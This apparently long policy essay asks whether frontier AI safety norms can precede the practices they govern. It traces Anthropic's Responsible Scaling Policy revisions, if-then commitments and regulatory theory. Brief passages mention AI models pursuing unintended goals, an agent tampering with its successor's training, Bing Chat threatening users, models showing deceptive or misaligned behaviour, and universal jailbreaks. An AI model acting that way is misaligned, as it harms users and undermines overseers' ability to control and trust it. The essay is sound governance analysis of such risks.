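# Can AI safety norms be written before the deployment practices they govern exist?

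## What a safety norm contains, and what it means to write one early

A safety norm is a stated rule, voluntary or legal, about what people must or must not do to keep a technology from causing serious harm. The first detailed norms for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems appeared in 2023, when companies began publishing policies on testing their own models for dangerous abilities. Binding law followed in Europe and the United States in 2025. These norms govern deployment practice, meaning how companies test a model, use it themselves, release it and monitor it.

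Much of that practice did not exist when people wrote the first rules for it, and people disagree about whether this is a problem. On the ex ante view, norms should come before the practice they govern, because harm may occur or habits become entrenched before the evidence arrives. On the co-evolution view, people who write rules before a practice exists will misjudge it, so they have to develop and revise the rules and the practice together.

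Biologists faced this disagreement in the 1970s over recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms), and again this century over gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. Diplomats and scientists have also occasionally agreed to ban something before anyone had used it. With the company policies of Anthropic and OpenAI and the new laws on general-purpose AI, there are six cases that can be used to test the two views.

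A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them. "Responsible scaling policies", such as Anthropic's, are one kind. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

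Most of these frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the example of a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. The form suits early rule-writing because people who disagree about when, or whether, a model will reach that point can still agree on what should happen if one does.

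### The five parts of a norm

A safety norm of this kind has a scope, a trigger, a measurement, a required safeguard and a revision rule. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed a similar division for company policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), with five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Limits correspond to the trigger, evaluation to the measurement, and protections and response to the safeguard, while accountability includes revision. METR's list omits scope, which a company writing rules for itself can largely take for granted but a legislature has to state.

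A norm's scope is the set of activities it covers. The hard case for AI is internal deployment, when a company uses a model it built, before or without releasing it to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes this from development because an internally deployed system is already doing tasks, though only for the company. It often has fewer restrictions than the public product. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and the system may be able to read the company's private code or launch training runs.

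A rule that starts at public release misses the risks that arise before it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that thieves can steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), employees can misuse it, and the model itself can pursue goals nobody intended, even during training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A company that keeps a model to itself has therefore not deployed it, so the legislature had to write separate duties for internal use.

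The trigger is the point at which a norm starts to require something. In an if-then commitment, it is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the promise takes effect. "Dangerous in biology" would be useless as a threshold, because two honest people could disagree about whether the same model met it. The Carnegie Endowment primer sets the threshold where a model's advice would give a certain kind of malicious person a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months.

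A threshold also needs a baseline. OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, measures the help a model gives relative to the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, each new model would become part of the baseline for judging the next one.

Measurement is how anyone knows that a model has reached the threshold, and it is probably the hardest part to write early. The ideal experiment for the weapons threshold is easy to describe. Give determined novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group the same things without the model, and see who succeeds. Nobody can run it, since success would mean the release of a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment describes a ladder of substitutes:

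- Participants attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty on a harmless stand-in. This is informative, but slow and expensive.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices over chat. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps, though it measures no actual model.
- The model, or a person using it, answers written questions about chemistry and biology. This is quick and cheap, and in 2024 it was the most common kind of test.

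The written questions are deliberately easier than the task people worry about, which is guiding a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that does badly on them would very likely make a poor adviser, so simple tests like these work well as long as models fail them. A good score doesn't show whether a model would make a good adviser.

That period has ended for biology, at least at one company. In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests could not establish that the risk was high. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are out by the time such studies finish. Anthropic was explaining why it had rewritten its own commitments, so it had some interest in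 calling the old thresholds unworkable. Still, the difficulty follows from the design of the tests, which the Carnegie primer had described two years earlier.

Rule-writers can reduce the problem by adding a buffer, so that a warning is triggered when a model seems near the threshold rather than clearly past it. Choosing the buffer's size requires a forecast of how fast the ability will grow. Testers may also underestimate a model's ability because they prompted it badly or gave it too few tools.

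The required safeguard is the measure that must be in place once the trigger is met. In the weapons example, the developer must keep users from extracting the advice, for instance by filtering requests, and must protect the weights from theft. The first safeguard is of little use without the second, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A developer that can do neither should not deploy the model, and under the Carnegie Endowment version of the rule should not even store it.

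A safety norm can specify a safeguard as a list of controls or as a result to achieve. A list is easier to check, but it goes out of date as attackers and tools change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force from July 2026, drops lists for future levels of capability because they are "overly rigid". It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

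The revision rule sets who may change the norm, when, on what evidence and with what public notice. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for their own updating, including the three that contain no capability thresholds, so every one of these companies expected its text to change. The provisions vary widely in strength. Microsoft committed to discussing possible improvements every six months. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised continuous updates, but the passage METR quotes specifies neither an interval nor a decision-maker. In California, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but that duty does not prevent the new text from being weaker.

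### Degrees of "before"

Writing a rule "before" the practice can mean several things. The practice may not exist yet. It may exist in a few laboratories, known mainly to the people who work there. Or it may already be widespread, in which case the rule is early only because the worst harm has not happened yet.

The upper levels of Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, were early in the strongest sense, because they described systems that nobody had built. The company modelled its scheme on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms, but Anthropic (2023) pointed out that the analogy fails here, since even the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist.

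New frontier models are normally used only inside a few laboratories at first. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months in internal use before their public release, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Outsiders therefore find it hard to judge how far ahead of practice a norm is being written. Internal use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and outside research that follow a public release, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they do. A legislature may believe it is writing a norm before a practice exists when the practice has already begun inside a laboratory.

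One norm can also be early in some parts and late in others. In the findings of Senate Bill 53, the California legislature noted that the major developers had already made frontier safety frameworks an industry best practice. The law's central duty, to write, publish and comply with such a framework, made an existing practice mandatory. But the law also told the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and that kind of reporting had not yet begun. It makes more sense to ask how early each part of a norm was than to assign one date to the whole norm.

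### From chat interface to agent

AI practice has also changed quickly while rules were already in force. Anthropic later described the language models of September 2023, when it wrote its first policy, as "essentially chat interfaces". A person typed a question, the model replied, and the person decided what to do with the answer. By February 2026, Anthropic noted, models could browse the web, write and run code, operate computers and carry out many steps on their own. A system that uses tools to pursue a long task in this way is called an agent.

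Companies use AI agents internally. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's statement that AI generated roughly 90 percent of the company's internal code. They also cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Executives have reasons to talk up such figures and targets, but the rule-writers took the prospect seriously. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a provision for internal models deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

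The change affects almost every part of a norm. For a chat interface, the trigger can be defined by the information and explanations the model can provide. For an agent, much depends on where it is deployed. One threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could meet that description in one company and not in another.

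A developer can test a product before it goes on sale, but Kwon and Casper observe that a company can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to other systems without a release that would prompt a test. Internal systems also need different safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop an agent from tampering with the training of its successor. To guard against that, a company needs code review, limits on access and monitoring of what the agent does.

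Some people in 2023 foresaw agents, at least in outline. Anthropic's first policy, published that year, already had a test for whether a model could replicate itself without human help. For more dangerous models, it required the company to log internal use and watch for unexpected attempts to act in the real world. This doesn't establish whether the thresholds and tests written for agents were any good.

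### Three questions for every case

The two questions to ask of each case are how much practice existed when people wrote the norm and which of its five parts they later changed. A norm whose safeguards lasted but whose measurements needed constant revision is a different kind of result from one whose scope was wrong from the start.

The third question is whether the change came from new knowledge, from cost and competition, or from an incident. The choice between the two views depends largely on the answer. If a rule's writers changed it because they had learned that it misdescribed the technology, that is evidence for the co-evolution view. If they changed it because compliance had become expensive and rivals were not complying, the rule may have been sound, and the change mostly reflects who was bound by it. If an accident prompted the change, the ex ante side can reply that the stricter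 rule should have been in place already.

The causes of a change are often mixed, and the evidence for them usually comes from whoever made it. Anthropic gave three reasons for its 2026 rewrite: the ambiguity of its thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that a company could hardly meet alone. Only the first is new knowledge about models.

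## The arguments for setting rules first and for learning first

### Collingridge's dilemma

People argued about when to regulate new technologies long before anyone worried about AI models. Both sides still start from a problem that David Collingridge described in *The social control of technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can predict its social effects. By the time people can see those effects, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, changing how people designed and used cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could have known then that air pollution would become a problem.

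Supporters of setting rules first take this as a reason to act early. Knowledge of a technology tends to grow with time, while the power to control it tends to shrink, so they would set rules before that power is lost. They can also argue that waiting makes rules harder to adopt. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, observes that an innovation's benefits are usually immediate and go to particular people, while its harms are delayed and spread across everyone. By the time the harms are clear, companies and customers have a lot to lose from a new rule.

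Collingridge's own remedy was that people should prefer decisions they can later reverse or correct, since they have to decide in ignorance. That applies to rules as much as to machines, so the co-evolution side can also cite him.

Technology regulation has a better record since 1980 than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways, and a regulator doesn't need to understand a new industrial process to know what its smoke will do. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest example of the dilemma, has killed far fewer people than its critics in the 1970s expected. The article puts projected radiation deaths at about zero for Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and about 4,000 for Chernobyl. It attributes this safety record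 to layers of backup systems and to the small number of competent organisations that run the plants.

The same article lists kinds of risk that people have controlled badly, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that description rather well. Even the successes mostly came late. For example, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before cleaning them up, which counts as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay.

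### Harm that nobody can undo

Some damage can't be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could become catastrophic, points out that stopping a system late may prevent further damage but doesn't reverse what has already happened. For example, a company can't take back model weights it has published, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments that more than 100 experts helped to produce.

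Irreversibility is a reason to have some rule, but it doesn't determine which one. A developer who guards against the wrong catastrophe may gain nothing. This problem is smaller for safeguards that work against many dangers. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, gives the example of strong security for model weights, which would probably help against risks that nobody has thought of yet. Automatic limits and precautionary shutdowns can also respond to a warning sign before anyone understands its cause. The argument from irreversible harm therefore supports general safeguards considerably better than it supports a precise threshold on one ability.

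A second argument for setting rules first is that people find it easier to promise restraint before money is at stake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on resources such as fisheries. Nobody knows exactly how many fish a fleet can catch without ruining the stock, and political pressure pushes officials to resolve the uncertainty in favour of a bigger catch. A company with a finished model and impatient customers is in a similar position when a safety test gives an ambiguous result. If it chose its safety threshold two years earlier, before it knew which product the threshold would delay, it has less room to interpret the result in its own favour.

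But a promise made before it requires any sacrifice may not last once it does. Karnofsky conceded this in his 2024 primer, warning that voluntary commitments should not be expected to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause letting a company stop complying if a rival that follows no such rules is close to building a more capable model. An early promise is worth much more if someone outside the company can enforce it, or at least if the company can't quietly rewrite it, so the rule for revising it matters a great deal.

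### The demand for evidence

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, an earlier bill on advanced AI, saying that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen researchers made the more qualified argument that the risks addressed by a highly committal policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to wait until they understood the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

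Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, answered that this can make the evidence harder to get. They don't dispute that policy should use evidence. Their complaint is that the available evidence is a skewed sample, for several reasons:

- Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
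- Some effects are harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily catch a language model making an openly hostile statement about a group, while subtler bias in how it describes people persists after training.
- A record of success says little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it.
- Companies that would face regulation employ or fund many of the researchers.

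Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns for delay. They report that five of the seventeen researchers had industry affiliations that the article did not list, though its authors later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. The missing disclosures are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

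The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a certain kind of release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model, assess its risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay substantive regulation, but is a reason to hurry with process regulation, because process rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process measures, from whistleblower protection to documenting how a developer would shut a system down.

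To the objection that the paperwork would burden developers, they reply that the largest companies had already promised to do the most demanding parts. Another objection is that reporting duties could lead to heavier regulation. They answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

This concedes quite a lot to the co-evolution view. Once both sides accept early reporting duties, they mostly disagree about whether to write early limits on what developers may do. Even a reporting duty can fail to cover the right models. Casper and colleagues defend laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute (the computing power used to train a model), because governments can't yet measure risk directly. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing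 power when it answers, which such a threshold doesn't count. The law would then miss some models it was meant to cover. That mistake is tolerable in a reporting duty, provided someone notices and fixes it.

### When to fix a rule's content

Economists of law have a more general account of when early rules are worth writing. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), used "rule" more narrowly than usual, for a law whose content officials work out before people act. A speed limit is a rule in this sense, but a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides after the drive what counted as unreasonable.

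Both approaches require someone to work out the right answer, and the question is whether doing so takes less effort before or after the event. As a simplification, suppose that working it out in advance takes effort A, working it out afterward takes effort B per case, and n cases will arise. Setting the rule in advance takes less effort if A is less than n times B. Speed limits easily meet this condition because millions of people drive on similar roads. For conduct that is rare and varied, officials who set rules in advance would waste effort on situations that never arise.

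On this account, 2023 was a poor time to write detailed rules for frontier models. A was high because hardly anyone had tested models for dangerous abilities, and n was small because only a handful of companies were training frontier models. In 2026, Anthropic moved from a rule to a standard, in Kaplow's sense, when it replaced lists of future safeguards with a demand for a strong argument.

But Kaplow's analysis also gives reasons to write rules early. People can follow a rule more reliably than a standard because they can easily find out what it requires before they act. If the harm is irreversible, a court that decides afterwards what "reasonable care" means is too late to prevent it. Standards also work poorly when the developer knows far more about its model than the regulator does, because the developer ends up judging its own compliance.

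Kaplow separates this question of timing from how detailed a law should be. An early rule can be simple, and a court can fill in a standard in great detail. Early rules don't have to be rigid, although the people who write them often make them so.

The co-evolution side worries most that a mistaken rule will stay in place. Matthew Wansley points out in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* (2016) that an agency weighing a rule's costs and benefits can at best get the balance right on the day it issues the rule. Science and prices then change, but the rule often doesn't, because agencies have other priorities and incentives not to act, and regulated firms may press them to leave it alone. A firm that has already planned its business around an outdated rule may prefer a bad rule to an unpredictable one.

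Collingridge's dilemma also applies to rules. A new rule is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what is wrong with it. By the time its faults are obvious, it is hard to change because people have built careers and compliance departments around it.

### Rules with planned revisions

One way to keep rules from becoming entrenched is to schedule their revision from the start. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American regulators who did this. A case qualified only if the government committed in advance to re-examining the policy from scratch and someone made a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination.

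The researchers found 32 initiatives that sounded like this, but only five met both conditions. More than half failed an initial check that someone had carried them out and that they involved substantive changes to existing rules. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that anyone had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without learning anything new. Others did learn but didn't act on it. The highway safety agency, for example, produced a series of studies of its past rules, but staff knew of no case in which it had used them to adjust a rule. The promises of updates in frontier safety frameworks could fail in the same ways.

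The best of the five was the federal air quality programme. In 1977 Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits for common pollutants every five years. Agency scientists summarise the new research, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials decide whether to change the limit. The limit on airborne particles first targeted visible black smoke. Studies then showed that smaller particles did more of the damage, so the agency changed the limit to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews. The process worked, although the agency missed its deadlines and some reviews began only after someone sued.

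Supporters of early rules can reasonably point out that a limit was in force the whole time. Although the first limit targeted the wrong particles, it gave regulators something to correct and researchers a reason to study the question. McCray and colleagues argue that presenting a rule as permanent removes that reason, because nobody funds research on a question that is considered settled.

All five programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from the people who change the rule. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent after cargo doors failed on some DC-10s in 1974, amid charges that the FAA had resisted the board's recommendations. By contrast, a company that writes its own frontier safety framework usually runs the tests, interprets the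 results and decides whether to change the policy.

Planned adaptation is rare partly because few people want it. Agencies worry about looking indecisive and about enforcing a rule they may soon soften, and they have little money to re-examine old decisions. In the cases where planned adaptation worked, outsiders imposed it. If the co-evolution view requires planned adaptation, its supporters have to explain who will set it up for AI.

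A related idea is to let people use a product early, under observation. Kenneth Oye's 2016 conference presentation *Lessons of the Past* described adaptive licensing of drugs. A regulator approves a drug earlier than usual, restricts it to the patients with the best balance of benefit and risk, follows them through registries and health records, and then revises the licence. OpenAI's iterative deployment, in which it releases models in steps and learns from how people use them, is similar but has no outside regulator.

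Scholars of science policy, working largely on nanotechnology in the 2000s, developed a broader approach called anticipatory governance. They wanted to build the ability to respond before anyone knew what the response should be, by preparing for several possible futures, consulting the public early and placing social scientists in laboratories while researchers were still making design choices. But according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, similar efforts, such as formal technology assessments and environmental impact assessments, have rarely guided decisions in advance, and have drifted toward easier questions or become procedural requirements.

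### The evidence dilemma and if-then commitments

Bengio and colleagues call the choice facing governments the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that could become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm. Collingridge's dilemma is similar, but both sides of it are unusually difficult in AI because the best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force.

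The report makes no policy recommendations, but it is meant to make the choice easier by collecting what is known. Even that is hard to do on time. The first report appeared in January 2025, and its writers soon decided that a yearly report was too slow and began adding shorter updates, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Meanwhile, China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures that require more evidence, such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting. These are roughly what Casper and colleagues had recommended.

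If-then commitments are a more direct attempt to combine the two views. The promise comes first, and the tests and safeguards can develop with practice. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and expected that many of the tests and safeguards then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two. In his account, companies would try them voluntarily, and industry standards and outside audits would follow. After perhaps two years, governments could turn the parts that had proved practical into law.

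In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), published three months later, Karnofsky argued that releasing early and iterating may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. That is the co-evolution view with a deadline attached. (In 2026 Karnofsky also defended Anthropic's looser commitments.)

Even the seventeen researchers who asked for a high standard of evidence wanted a blueprint matching possible future conditions to policy responses. The AI news outlet Transformer noted that this closely resembled if-then commitments. Some evidence suggests that such commitments can work under uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added stronger safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

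According to the primer, if-then commitments suit dangers that a developer can prevent at a recognisable point, such as help with a weapon. One limitation it describes is that they work much less well for harm that builds up through many small incidents, because there may be no moment when the "if" clearly comes true. Another is that the commitments may not be ready in time if AI moves very fast.

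*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should honour the commitments they would have made in the past. For example, someone in 2020 might have committed to pausing AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since done this, or come close, and development has continued. A supporter of the co-evolution view could answer that the 2020 trigger would have been too crude, because an odd result in a laboratory test is very different from a model that can really deceive its developers.

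People who keep revising a threshold as models approach it may be learning that the threshold was wrong, or they may just be getting used to the danger. Both explanations are plausible and can look the same from the outside, but the case for learning first depends on telling them apart.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise.

Suppose there are two periods. A new technology is dangerous with probability p, and at the end of the first period everyone learns whether it is. Safeguards cost C per period. Without them, a dangerous technology does harm H in the first period. A rule written at the start prevents only a share q of that harm, because the rule-makers may have misjudged the danger. If the technology turns out to be safe, they relax the rule at a cost of R. If they instead wait to write a rule and the technology turns out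 to be dangerous, they must impose one on settled practice at an extra cost of T. Either way, they know enough by the second period to write a rule that works.

The expected cost of writing the rule first is the cost of safeguards in period one, plus the harm the rule fails to prevent, plus either continued safeguards or the cost of relaxing the rule:

C + p(1−q)H + pC + (1−p)R

The expected cost of waiting is the full harm, plus a late rule and its safeguards, if the technology is dangerous:

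pH + p(T + C)

The term pC appears in both and cancels. Moving the remaining harm to one side leaves pqH, the harm that the early rule can be expected to prevent. So writing first is cheaper if:

C + (1−p)R < p(qH + T)

The left side is what the early rule costs, including the chance of having to undo it. The right side is what it can be expected to save. Take C = 10, R = 5, T = 30 and p = 0.1:

| Harm (H) | Share prevented (q) | Left side | Right side | Cheaper choice |
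|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 14.5 | 9 | Waiting |
| 200 | 1 | 14.5 | 23 | Writing first |
| 200 | 0.5 | 14.5 | 13 | Waiting |

The second row represents the ex ante argument from severe harm, and the third represents the co-evolution argument from misdirected rules. With a harm of 200, the early rule is worth writing if it prevents more than about 58 percent of that harm. The third result reverses if p is 0.12 instead of 0.1, with writing first ahead at 14.4 against 15.6. Nobody knows the probability of a new kind of danger to within two percentage points, so people could agree on everything else here and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

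Entrenchment matters less than Collingridge's work might suggest. In the first row, T would have to rise from 30 to more than 85 before writing first became the better choice. But avoiding entrenchment can be enough to justify a low-cost rule. Suppose a reporting duty costs 1, costs nothing to relax and prevents no harm, but lets a government introduce a proper rule later without incurring T. The duty is worthwhile because its cost of 1 is less than the expected saving of 3. Casper and colleagues make roughly this argument for early process regulation.

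The example leaves out several things that matter, most obviously catastrophic harm. It treats a 10 percent chance of losing 200 as equal to a certain loss of 20, which is a strange way to think about a disaster that leaves nobody to learn from it. The legal scholar Daniel Farber argues that cost-benefit analysis gives little useful guidance on climate change, and that policy should focus on making catastrophic outcomes less likely. But if H is large enough, the inequality favours almost any early rule with some chance of helping, however small p is, so people on the co-evolution side are right to be suspicious of this argument.

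The calculation also leaves out competitors. If one company adopts safeguards and its competitors don't, it loses business, which raises C, and a competitor may cause the harm anyway, which lowers q. A rule can therefore be worthwhile for a whole industry but not for one company. The company pays for the safeguards while the public bears much of the harm, so a company that does this calculation for itself will set H too low and wait too long.

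Finally, the example assumes that everyone learns the truth on schedule and then acts on it. A strict ban may prevent the experience that would have shown it to be unnecessary, while a reporting duty may speed up learning. And on Wansley's argument, people may never relax a needless rule, and would then bear C in every later period.

### What each view predicts

Supporters of either view can explain almost any outcome afterwards, so we should state in advance what we would expect from the six cases under each view.

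If the ex ante view is right, the central parts of early norms should mostly survive, especially their scope and required safeguards. Where people weakened them, they should have done so mainly because of cost and competition. Anthropic and OpenAI should have loosened their commitments as they had more revenue at stake, even where no new evidence showed the commitments were mistaken. Bans agreed before anyone used the banned thing should last longest, because nobody depended on it yet. Rules for gain-of-function research, which laboratories were already doing, should have met more resistance than the rules for recombinant DNA that biologists began to draft around the time of their 1975 meeting at Asilomar.

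The co-evolution view predicts that people will revise triggers and measurements most often, because those parts depend most on how the technology behaves. It also predicts that these revisions will follow new knowledge, tightening some requirements and relaxing others, as happened with air pollution. If the view is right, provisions about systems that nobody had built should have fared worse than provisions about existing ones. Norms with a working revision rule should also outlast those with only a promise to review, and early bans should hold only where people could define the banned thing without much experience of it.

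An early rule that its writers dropped because of new knowledge would count against the ex ante view. A detailed rule written with almost no practice to go on, and which then hardly needed to change, would count against the co-evolution view. So would a case where people waited to learn, learned that the danger was real, and by then could no longer agree on a rule.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that people have generally controlled risks from scientific research better than risks from technology already in wide use. If the early rules for recombinant DNA worked better than the early rules for AI, that may be because a few laboratories are easier to govern than a general-purpose product, regardless of when the rules were written.

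## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had issued eight more versions by July 2026. It explains most of the changes in the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), so readers can follow the policy closely from version to version. But these are the company's own explanations, and the timing of a change sometimes matters as much as the stated reason.

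### Two detailed levels and a blank

The first version grouped models and precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. The ASL-3 release rules dealt mainly with people of modest resources and expertise who might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely blank because it couldn't yet specify safeguards for models several generations away, and it hoped to fill in those levels once it knew more.

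Anthropic's central promise was not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, as its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later restated. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

The company built a testing schedule around this promise, with tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for more efficient methods) or after three months of smaller improvements. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that a model that passed could increase fourfold before its next test and remain below that level. The schedule depended on predicting how dangerous abilities grow with compute, which the company later found it couldn't do.

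Anthropic has since said it hoped the policy would require its staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and put pressure on other developers to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Anthropic made its promise unconditional even though it expected that some safeguards at the upper levels would be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and it hoped that governments would be helping by then.

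### What a year of use changed

Version 2.0 followed in October 2024. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented it as a more flexible approach that kept the promise about safeguards. The company also reviewed its own compliance, and Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
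- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy tests with better ones without amending the policy, which the old text arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests like these can underestimate what a model can do.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and relied on rough predictions instead.

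The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, then changed the rules it had failed to meet. It extended the deadline to six months because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of improving the tests. It dropped the sixfold buffer because testing methods could not support a precise figure. It also replaced a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on drawing out a model's abilities with a requirement that testers match the effort a real attacker would make.

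It is partly fair to say that Anthropic rewrote the deadline to fit its own conduct. That criticism is less fair for the buffer, because a stricter company would have had the same trouble producing the number.

Version 2.0 made a larger change to what counted as passing. The first policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance and its board approved. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This is more demanding in one respect, because an inconclusive test no longer works in the developer's favour. But outsiders can check whether a company ran a named test much more easily than whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold.

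One of the 2023 triggers had also been too strict. The first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason to move to ASL-3. Anthropic had included this trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had chosen, did not justify ASL-3 safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. Writing the trigger early probably did little harm, because it erred on the side of caution and Anthropic corrected it before having to act on it.

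The levels also changed meaning. In 2023 an ASL described both a kind of model and a set of safeguards. From 2024 it described only the safeguards, so that the company could match protections to particular abilities. A model might need strong protection against misuse in biology and much less elsewhere, and a single level for the whole model didn't allow for that difference.

### ASL-3 in practice

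Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It also removed a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company had built models at the current one. Anthropic said this was because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, and it promised to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the old promise was the mechanism for filling in the blank upper levels, and Anthropic removed it eleven months before it gave up on defining those levels.

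On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time.

The company argued that the weapons risk at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said such access is more likely to come from a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument has a gap, since one employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone an unguarded model. It also doesn't rely on any new discovery about models. The reasoning may be sincere, but the company was about to come under the standard and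 had a reason to narrow it, so it is hard to count this change as learning.

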